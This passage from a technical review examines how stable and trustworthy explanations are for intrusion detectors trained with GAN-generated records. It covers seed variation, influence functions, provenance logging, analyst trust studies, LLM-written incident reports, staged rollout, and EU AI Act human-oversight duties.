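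Stable explanations are easier to compare, but stability is not evidence that the detector has learned a sound rule. The stable feature in the 5G data is "Seq", whose name suggests a sequence number. If it only counts records, the detector has consistently learned an artefact.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) measured the disagreement in more detail on tables of financial and medical data. It trained 500 networks per dataset, drew 24 of them, and compared their attributions for the same records in all 276 possible pairs. It also retrained networks after leaving out a single training record. The table gives the average Spearman correlation, for which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

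| Dataset | Same record, networks with different seeds | Same record, networks trained with one record left out | Different records, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Seizures | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin doses | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult income | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

On the seizure data, two networks' explanations of the same record differed about as much as one network's explanations of two unrelated records. This difference did not show up in accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.002 or less among the networks trained with one record left out on every dataset except German credit. The attributions were plain gradients, which are cruder than integrated gradients or SHAP, so explanations from other methods may agree more across networks.

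Random sampling inside an explanation method also adds variation, but it may matter less than the network's own seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that changing the network's seed moved the importance scores much more than changing the explanation method's seed. The study explained predictions about students on online courses using counterfactual explanations, which show how a record would have to change to alter the prediction. An auditor should measure both kinds of variation on the detector in question.

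### A paired training test

A researcher can test whether GAN-generated records change what a detector relies on by training the same network with and without them and keeping everything else the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates several reasons why explanations disagree, including random error in SHAP and changes in the explanation method, training seed or type of model. The test below fixes the method and the type of model and measures the effect of the seeds.

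1. Split the real data by recording session, and set aside real attacks that neither the detector nor the generator will see. Compute the scaling from the real training records.
2. Prepare three training sets. With 1,000 benign flows and 20 real attacks, one uses a class weight of 50, one contains 50 copies of each attack, and one adds 980 GAN records. In all three, attacks and benign flows have equal total weight.
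3. Train ten networks on each, with different seeds. For the GAN version, train a new generator every time.
4. Explain the same held-out real attacks with all 30 networks, using the same explanation method, settings and background records.
5. For each network, rank the features by the average size of their attributions. Treat closely related features, such as bytes, duration and bytes per second, as one group.
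6. Calculate the rank correlation for every pair of networks. Compare the pairs trained in the same way with the pairs trained in different ways.

Equal class weights avoid the problem in the forensic study, which changed the class proportions and added synthetic records at the same time. Training with class weights and training with duplicated records minimize nearly the same error, so the networks' rankings should agree about as well between these two groups as within either one. If they do not, some detail of the training procedure is affecting the rankings, and the comparison with the GAN group is not yet safe to interpret.

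Step 4 uses a common background because changing the background sample can by itself change a ranking. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, explained deep-learning models of hospital data using random background samples of different sizes. The SHAP values and rankings fluctuated, but less so as the samples grew. The most and least important variables kept their ranks better than those in the middle. An audit should therefore also report how many of the top features two networks share, since a low correlation may come mostly from changes among the middle ranks.

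*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) follows a similar protocol to compare repeatedly trained medical models. It uses the same explanation method, background and 200 held-out patients for every model, and all of those patients lie near the boundary between the two predicted classes. An auditor of an intrusion detector should not test only samples near the boundary, because that would leave out the attacks that the detector catches easily and the ones it misses completely.

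Reporting the result as a number takes little extra work. *An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN* compares SHAP rankings from a detector trained jointly by 4, 8 or 12 participants. It reports correlations between 0.905 and 0.944, with eight to ten of the top ten features in common. The forensic study could have reported the same measures instead of "high" and "reduced".

### When a correlation of 0.6 means drift

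Suppose two networks, one trained with class weights and the other with GAN records, rank five features of a password-guessing attack as follows. The ranks are invented.

| Feature | Rank with class weights | Rank with GAN records | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between packets | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Packets from server | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Packets from client | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
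| Mean packet length | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Here the squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 120 = 0.6.

It is tempting to conclude that the generator pushed the gap between packets from first place to third. But a new seed might have done the same. Importance drift is a reasonable conclusion only if networks trained in the same way agree better than 0.6. These invented averages, each taken over many pairs, would lead to different conclusions:

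| Agreement among class-weight networks | Agreement among GAN networks | Agreement between the two groups | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | Seeds explain the difference |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 | GAN records shift the ranking in a consistent direction |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.60 | GAN records make the ranking unstable |

For the case in the last row, the auditor should train several networks on the output of a single generator. If those networks agree well, the instability comes from differences between generators, and the operator should keep the exact generator used to train the deployed detector.

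With few features, high correlations can also easily arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 21 have a correlation of at least 0.6 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would correlate that strongly 17.5% of the time. Comparing more features and more networks gives a clearer answer.

Each network belongs to many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence. The auditor can instead shuffle the labels "class weights" and "GAN" among the networks and recalculate how much agreement within groups exceeds agreement between them. With ten networks per group, there are 92,378 ways to divide them, and drift is credible if very few produce a gap as large as the observed one. With three per group, there are only ten ways, so even the largest possible gap would arise by chance one time in ten.

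If attributions vary widely between seeds, averaging them across networks can help. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* found that attributions averaged over groups of up to 20 networks were much more consistent than those from single networks. An auditor could compare the group averages to see the typical effect of GAN records. The averages would describe the operator's detector only if the operator runs the whole group rather than a single network.

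Drift in the feature ranking is not always harmful, because a generator that weakens a shortcut would also cause it. The auditor has to check which features changed rank, then alter those features in valid records and test the detector on traffic from another network. A Trustee tree for each network could suggest what to alter.

Even if the networks agree closely, all 30 may share a testbed artefact, because they all learned from the same captured attacks. A benign background may also hide the generator's artefact and make the networks appear to agree, so step 4 should include a second set of explanations that uses synthetic attacks as the background for all three groups.

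### Tracing one decision to its training records

The paired test shows whether synthetic records changed the detector's explanations overall. An auditor who is investigating one false alarm may want to know which training records were behind it. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. If z is a training record and f(x) is the detector's score for the flow x, then removing z changes that score by about

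(1 ÷ n) × ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training records. ∇L(z) lists how the training error on z would change with each weight in the network, and ∇f(x) lists how the score for x would change with each weight. H is a table describing the curvature of the average training error, meaning how its slopes change as the weights move.

Each training record pulls the weights towards values that reduce its own loss, and at the end of training these pulls balance. Removing record z takes away one pull. H⁻¹ converts that into a shift of the weights, and ∇f(x) converts the shift into a change of score. The auditor calculates this change for every training record and sorts the results. If the records that did most to raise a false alarm's score are all synthetic, and all have packet lengths that disagree with bytes divided by packets, the auditor has a specific possible cause, and could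 confirm it by deleting those records and retraining over several seeds.

Influence functions are much less reliable for estimating how far synthetic records as a whole drove a decision. For example, a model with a single weight might learn the average of one feature over 20 real attacks with the value 0 and 980 synthetic attacks with the value 1. The average is 0.98. According to the formula, removing one synthetic record lowers it by 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00002, which is almost exactly right. Adding up the estimates for all 980 gives 0.0196, but actually removing them all would lower the average from 0.98 to 0, which is 50 times as much.

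The formula fails here because it assumes the rest of the training set hardly changes. Each synthetic record has little influence while 979 similar ones remain. For a heavily augmented class, the auditor should instead retrain without the synthetic records, as the paired test does.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the error, but developers of deep networks often stop earlier. In these networks, many combinations of weights give nearly the same error, so H may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each entry on H's diagonal, but the choice of constant can change the order of the records. Even the small network described at the beginning, with 9,409 weights and offsets, has an H with about 88.5 million entries, so larger networks require approximations.

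*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* reports that leaving out one training record and retraining lowered the average correlation between attributions to 0.57 on the seizure data. Retraining a deep network is evidently not always the small, smooth adjustment that the formula describes.

Influence functions can misjudge how much a single captured attack affected a detector trained with GAN-generated data. Their formula treats the synthetic records as fixed, but each of the 20 real attacks also helped to train the generator, so removing one would have changed the 980 synthetic records as well.

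### Records an auditor needs

All of these tests require knowing where each training record came from. An operator should collect that information while building the detector, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| What to keep | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| The captured traffic, its hash, and the version and settings of the flow exporter | Rebuild the real records and check suspicious ones against the packets |
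| The source of every training record: captured, duplicated, interpolated or GAN-generated | Calculate the number and share of real records in each class |
| A list of the records that the generator learned from | Look for copies and for test records that leaked into training |
| The generator itself, with its code, settings, seed and stopping point | Produce more records and measure how common an artefact is |
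| The filtering rule and the synthetic records it rejected | See whether the filter removed unusual but valid attacks |
| The data split, scaling, detector settings and training seeds | Repeat the paired test |
| The explanation method, its settings and the background records | Recalculate the attributions |

Vela and Pellicer provide the best example of this practice among the systems above. They store the original datasets as read-only files with hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. They also log the input hash, the output hash and the time of every later step. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, but not that its labels are right.

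Their pipeline also has four settings that control generation: the number of benign records, the number of records for each attack class, the minimum number of real records per class that the generator sees, and the total size of the generator's training set. The paper names these settings but does not give their values, and the code was not yet public when they wrote it, so outside readers cannot rebuild the synthetic data from a description of the log alone.

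The order of processing also needs to be recorded. *A Hybrid CTGAN-SMOTE and VAE-LSTM Framework for Interpretable Intrusion Detection* applies SMOTE before CTGAN. If the generator learned from SMOTE's interpolated records as well as the captured ones, part of its output is two steps removed from real traffic, which the label "synthetic" alone would not show.

The operator must also keep the source information out of the detector's inputs, because it could reveal the label. Row numbers can also reveal the label if the synthetic records are grouped at the end of the file. The operator should therefore store the source information in a separate file and remove columns such as "id" before training.

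## How explanations affect analysts' trust and operators' oversight

An explanation that helps an auditor test a detector may not help an analyst judge an alert, and vice versa. An auditor can spend weeks on testing, while an analyst may have less than a minute for an alert and has to decide whether it is right, not whether the explanation matches the detector.

### One alert, four steps

Many organisations handle alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the network and responds to attacks. Suppose the team receives the alert for the password-guessing flow, with a score of 0.97 and a list of attributions:

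| Step | What the analyst has to find out | What the attributions supply |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Is the alert probably real, and how important is the server? | Fields to check first, such as the short gaps between packets |
| Investigation | Did a guess succeed, and what did the attacker do next? | Perhaps a pattern to search for in other flows |
| Response | What would stop the attacker, and who else would it affect? | Very little |
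| Feedback | Was the alert wrong, and why? | A clue if many false alarms share the same top feature |

The analyst still needs the server's login records to find out whether a password guess succeeded. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that sorts useful context into five types: facts about the device, its activity, its location, the timing, and links to other events. A flow record without addresses covers little beyond the activity and timing of one connection.

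Analyst feedback carries an extra risk in a GAN-augmented detector because the generator can multiply labelling mistakes. Suppose an analyst wrongly confirms one false alarm as an attack, and the operator adds it to the 20 correctly labelled attacks that the generator learns from. If the generator reproduced this mix, it would base one in 21 of its synthetic attacks on the false alarm, or about 47 of 980. Feedback on alerts also leaves out the attacks that the detector missed, because nobody reviews them.

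### Ninety-nine attacks among ten thousand alerts

Take a network that carries one million flows a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with 99% recall catches 99 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raises alerts on 9,999 of the 999,900 benign flows. The analysts receive 10,098 alerts, and fewer than 1% are real. In general,

precision = (recall × share of attacks) ÷ (recall × share of attacks + false-alarm rate × share of benign flows)

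Raising recall to 100% would add one true alert. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes far more difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 49.7% |

The table keeps recall at 99%, although a stricter threshold would normally lower it.

Triaging the 10,098 alerts would take about 53 hours at 19 seconds per alert, which is roughly the average time in an alert-triage experiment in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026).

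The low base rate also limits how much an explanation can help the analyst judge whether an alert is real. Before the analyst reads it, the odds that the alert is real are 1 to 101. Suppose that short gaps between packets rank first in the explanation for 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. Seeing them ranked first triples the odds, but the chance that the alert is real is still only about 3%. They would have to rank first over 100 times as often for true alerts as for false ones to make a real attack more likely than a false alarm. An explanation that seems equally plausible for both kinds of alert doesn't help the analyst distinguish them.

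### Trust and warranted reliance

Trust is an analyst's willingness to accept what the detector reports. Reliance is warranted if the analyst accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. More trust can therefore lead to better or worse decisions. With invented figures, suppose a detector is right about 14 of 20 cases:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
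| Analyst A | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Analyst B | 12 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 17 of 20 |

Analyst A trusts the detector more but makes three more mistakes. Researchers who measured only trust would prefer the explanation A saw. To measure reliance, researchers need to deliberately include wrong outputs and report how often people accept them.

Singh and colleagues summarise earlier findings on how to present advice. Recommendations with explanations can speed up decisions, but people may rely on them too much. Delaying the recommendation reduces that problem, but experienced analysts may then rely on it too little. Their assistant, ContextBuddy, uses SHAP to show the evidence for and against each type of attack and leaves the classification to the user, without recommending one.

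### What controlled studies have measured

ContextBuddy learns which groups of features analysts consulted in past investigations and suggests groups for each new alert. Real investigation histories are scarce, so Singh and colleagues trained software agents to simulate analysts. They then tested ContextBuddy with 13 people who were not security analysts. With a single set of suggestions per alert, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. Results were mixed when the user and ContextBuddy exchanged suggestions over several rounds.

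This is encouraging evidence that better-chosen information helps novices. But the experiment tested the whole assistant, so it does not show that SHAP caused the gain, and experienced analysts might already know which features to consult.

Rajhans's experiment is the closest to ordinary triage. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged whether 16 simulated alerts were real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. Each participant saw four alerts with each of four explanation styles: a confidence display, two or three sentences of prose, a counterfactual, and a hybrid in which the prose was available behind a confidence bar. In one counterfactual, the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats.

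| | Confidence | Prose | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The style of explanation substantially affected accuracy, although the 17-point gap between confidence alone and the hybrid amounts to about 16 of 96 decisions. The hybrid and the counterfactual did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Rajhans cautions that the sample is small.

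No participant worked without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that explanations are better than a label alone. It also did not test lists of feature attributions, and the recommendations came from a fixed template built on a language model, not from a trained intrusion detector.

The evidence on over-reliance is weaker. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the prose uncritically, but gives no rate for accepting wrong recommendations. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, which by itself can't show whether that trust was justified. The count of changed decisions includes any change, so it could include switches from right answers to wrong ones.

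Rajhans recommends giving junior analysts a prose explanation first, then counterfactuals. This fits poorly with the finding that novices trusted prose too much. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents the guidelines as preliminary.

Counterfactuals can also produce impossible flow records. A slider that lengthens the gap between packets would have to adjust the flow's duration too, or the analyst could misinterpret the new score.

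### X-THREAT and its 84% trust score

*X-THREAT* (Qaisarani, Badri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on analysts' trust in a detector trained with GAN-generated data. Its detector processes short sequences of flows with a convolutional network, a recurrent network, and an attention layer that weights some flows more than others. A VAE-GAN generates the synthetic attacks. Its variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it. The VAE then generates new records from sampled values of those numbers, and a Wasserstein critic pushes them to resemble the real data.

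Two further steps decide which synthetic records to keep. A clustering method groups the compressed real records, and each synthetic record takes the label of the nearest group. A scoring rule then rejects records whose ports, timing or duration do not fit the attack. These are the results for three rare classes in CICIDS2017:

| Class | Real records | Synthetic records | Real share | F1 without synthetic records | F1 with them |
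|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 11 | 100 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 180 | 17% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Web brute force | 120 | 240 | 33% | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The caps on synthetic records are a sensible precaution, but the gains are hard to accept as reported. Qaisarani and colleagues count only 11 Heartbleed and 36 Infiltration records in CICIDS2017. If the generator had access to all of them, none remained for an independent test. They also state that they withheld both classes from training to test the detector on unseen attacks. They may have run separate experiments, but they do not explain how those experiments relate, and they report no separate scores for the unseen classes. They compared class-weighted training with ordinary training only after adding the synthetic records, so the comparison does not show whether class weights alone would have done as well.

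The explanation module starts with SHAP values and multiplies each one by a weight for the context:

φ′ᵢ = φᵢ × wᵢ(C)

where φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i and C stands for circumstances such as the protocol, the time of day and the detector's confidence. The article's example is a flow to port 8080 outside busy hours:

| Feature | SHAP value | Context weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between packets | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
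| Bytes sent | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Destination port 8080 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| Protocol | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Source port | 0.18 | 1.1 | 0.20 |

The destination port moves from third place to first, and a template turns the top features into a sentence about suspicious traffic on port 8080. The values no longer have to add up to the difference between the flow's score and the average score, and in the example their sum rises from 1.46 to 1.51. The change therefore does not preserve SHAP's theoretical consistency, although Qaisarani and colleagues claim that it does.

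An analyst may well want to know that port 8080 is unusual at night, but the detector relied more on the gap between packets. Anyone checking whether the detector uses a shortcut can't see this in the reweighted list. The interface could show the SHAP values and the context side by side.

The 84% trust score comes from ratings of these explanations. Qaisarani and colleagues describe the participants in one passage as 20 SOC analysts, and in another as 12 people with expertise in cybersecurity and traffic analysis who each rated 20 cases. For each case, these participants saw the detector's prediction with a standard SHAP explanation, a LIME explanation and the context-aware one. They rated how well the explanations fitted known attack behaviour and how easy they were to understand, as well as their own confidence in the detector's decision.

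Average trust was 84% for the context-aware explanations. For standard SHAP, it was 67% in the article's table and 62% in its chart, and for LIME it was 69% in the table and 70% in the chart. The context-aware explanations were clearly trusted most in both, but the mismatched figures make the size of the difference uncertain.

The article reports no figure for the correctness of the participants' decisions. Qaisarani and colleagues define a score that includes it,

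I = accuracy × confidence ÷ decision time

but report only the confidence, in the form of the trust score. They give no value for accuracy, decision time or I itself. The formula would be a poor guide anyway because it rewards misplaced confidence. Suppose people with one explanation are right 80% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6, and take 30 seconds. People with another are right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9, and take 20 seconds. The first group scores 0.016 and the second 0.027, although the second makes twice as many mistakes.

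The task also gave participants little reason to distrust the detector. Its accuracy on CICIDS2017 was 96.3%, so a random set of 20 cases would contain less than one error on average. High trust ratings may have been appropriate for those cases.

The article's definition of fidelity also changes, from how well the explanation matches the detector to how well the highlighted features match known attack behaviour. An accurate explanation of a detector that relies on an artefact should score low on the second measure. The reported rise in fidelity from 0.79 to 0.87 therefore does not show that the context-aware explanations describe the detector more accurately than standard SHAP does. The study also did not compare explanations of detectors trained with and without synthetic records, so it does not show how those records affected trust.

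### When an explanation changes the alerting rules

Explanations can also lead operators to change a threshold or a rule. Almufarreh, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call this "explainability-as-intervention". They compare a detector without explanations, the same detector with explanations that nobody acts on, and the same detector with changes guided by the explanations. The design is good because explanations alone should not change the alerts.

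The article tested a random forest with 100 trees, trained on UNSW-NB15 after some of the majority class was discarded. The detector was neither a deep network nor GAN-augmented. SHAP and LIME gave high weight to bytes sent, bytes received and duration, which suggested that the forest was misclassifying large legitimate transfers as attacks. Preset rules then adjusted the threshold and refined the alerts. The article calls these rules "analysts", but no human analysts took part.

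The false-positive rate fell from 18% to 6% overall and from 20% to 7% for large transfers. However, Almufarreh and colleagues did not report the three conditions separately or test ordinary threshold tuning without explanations. Raising the threshold can lower false positives on its own, so the result does not show that the explanations helped. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare recall before and after the change. If the detector missed more real attacks at the new threshold, the change might have made it worse.

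The starting false-positive rate of 18% is hard to reconcile with the forest's reported precision of 94.8% and recall of 96.1%. Those figures imply a rate of about 3% if 35% of the test records were attacks, the share given for the dataset, or about 5% if half were. The 18% therefore probably comes from a different test. Even a rate of 6% would produce almost 60,000 false alerts a day on the network with one million daily flows.

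A convincing test would give two teams the same validation data and false-alarm target. One team would tune the detector with explanations and the other without them. The test would then compare how many attacks each team's detector caught in later traffic.

### Reports written by a language model

A language model can turn a label and a few feature values into an incident report. *From Detection to Response* (Islam and Saha, 2026) describes such a system for denial-of-service attacks. Three neural networks classify each flow as benign, denial of service from one source (DoS), or distributed denial of service from many sources (DDoS). The system selects five features and looks up a prepared sentence about each. It then retrieves passages from 14 security documents and gives everything to Llama 3 8B, a small language model that runs locally. The model writes a report with recommendations and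 citations.

Islam and Saha scored 36 reports by comparing them with reference texts. ROUGE-2, which measures shared pairs of words, rose from 0.139 without retrieved passages to 0.314 with them. BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, rose from 0.866 to 0.904. No analyst used the reports, so the study does not show whether they led to better or faster decisions.

The scoring method also favours retrieval. Islam and Saha assembled the reference texts from published guidance, and the collection that the system searches includes several of the same sources. They credit the gains to text taken directly from those references. There were only three reference texts, one for each class, so the scores don't measure whether a report describes the particular alert correctly, and a report that named the wrong server could score just as well.

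Errors in the labels would carry over into the advice. Islam and Saha relabelled exploits, reconnaissance and two other kinds of attack as DDoS to fit UNSW-NB15 into three classes, so an attack that exploits a server flaw could trigger a report on how to withstand a flood of traffic.

The prepared sentences can also make an artefact sound like evidence. For example, the report would suggest forged packets for a time-to-live of 245, even though packets from some devices start at 255 and would arrive with 245 after crossing ten routers. Time-to-live also exposed the testbed's layout in CICIDS2017. A fluent explanation of this field could make a shortcut more convincing, especially to novices like those who accepted prose too readily in Rajhans's experiment.

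### Why blocking needs more evidence than an alert

Islam and Saha assign "fully automated response" to any alert with a confidence of at least 0.95. On CICIDS2018, most correct predictions had a confidence between 0.98 and 1.00, so this rule would remove people from most decisions. The networks still misclassified 150 of 116,248 benign flows, or 0.13%. At that rate, one million benign flows a day would produce about 1,290 false detections. The paper does not report how many of the 150 had a confidence above 0.95, or whether outputs with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

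A false alert costs an analyst's time, but a false block can cut off a customer or interrupt a hospital's systems. Let p be the probability that an alert is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping an attack saves $10,000, an investigation costs $20 and a wrongful block costs $2,000. Investigating is worthwhile if

p × 10,000 > 20, so p > 0.2%

and blocking without an investigation is worthwhile if

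p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 2,000, so p > 16.7%

The detector with 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones has a precision of about 1%. Its alerts are worth investigating because doing so would cost about $202,000 in total and prevent up to $990,000 of damage. Blocking every flow it flags would prevent the same amount of damage but cause about $20 million of damage.

An attacker who knows what triggers automatic blocking could also forge packets that seem to come from a business partner, causing the operator's defence to block the partner. Narrow rules like those xNIDS generates limit the damage, but an operator still has to test them on benign traffic.

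### Controls that stay with the operator

The operator should set separate thresholds for raising alerts and for blocking, using recent traffic from its own network. Verifying a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of benign traffic. If a test on n independent benign flows produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 benign flows with no false alarms, and more in practice because flows from the same session resemble each other.

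Test results are even more uncertain for rare attacks. A detector that catches all 20 held-out attacks could still have a true recall of only 86%. Adding synthetic attacks to the test set would not reduce this uncertainty, because they only test how well the detector recognises the generator's output.

A staged rollout limits the harm from errors that these tests miss:

1. Run the new detector silently beside the old one and compare their decisions.
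2. Let it raise alerts, but leave every response to analysts.
3. Allow short, automatic blocks on a small part of the network, with a list of services that it must never block.
4. Extend the blocking only if false blocks and missed attacks stay within limits set in advance.

At each stage, someone on duty needs the authority and the means to stop the automation. To be able to roll back, the operator needs to keep the previous detector with its scaling factors, thresholds and rules, because the old network may give different scores if its inputs are scaled with new factors. Every automatic block should expire on its own, so that the new detector's mistaken blocks don't stay in place indefinitely after a rollback.

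The operator should treat a detector trained on a new batch of synthetic records as a new version, even if the network's design and the real data have not changed. In the K-IPO experiments, feature rankings after augmentation with CTGAN varied widely from one run to the next, so an earlier audit may not apply. The operator should check the new records for impossible feature values, then retest the detector on real attacks that no generator was trained on. With provenance records, the operator can trace a new fault to the batch that introduced it.

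Operators also need to test how much analysts rely on explanations. They can slip alerts with known answers into the queue, including incorrect alerts with persuasive explanations, and record how often analysts accept them. If explanations raise acceptance of correct and incorrect alerts equally, they are increasing trust without improving judgement.

### When the EU AI Act requires human oversight

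The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

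Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside this class. Annex III of the Act covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A detector that only looks for attacks on a power company's network would normally be excluded for this reason. A system that also shuts down pumps when their readings look dangerous might not be excluded, because it has a second purpose.

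A recital guides the interpretation of the law but is not binding, so operators should get legal advice on borderline cases. Annex III also covers systems intended for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, so a detector could be high-risk if a company acquired it partly for that purpose.

The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Other rules, such as the NIS2 directive on network security, can impose duties on an operator whose detector is not high-risk under the AI Act.
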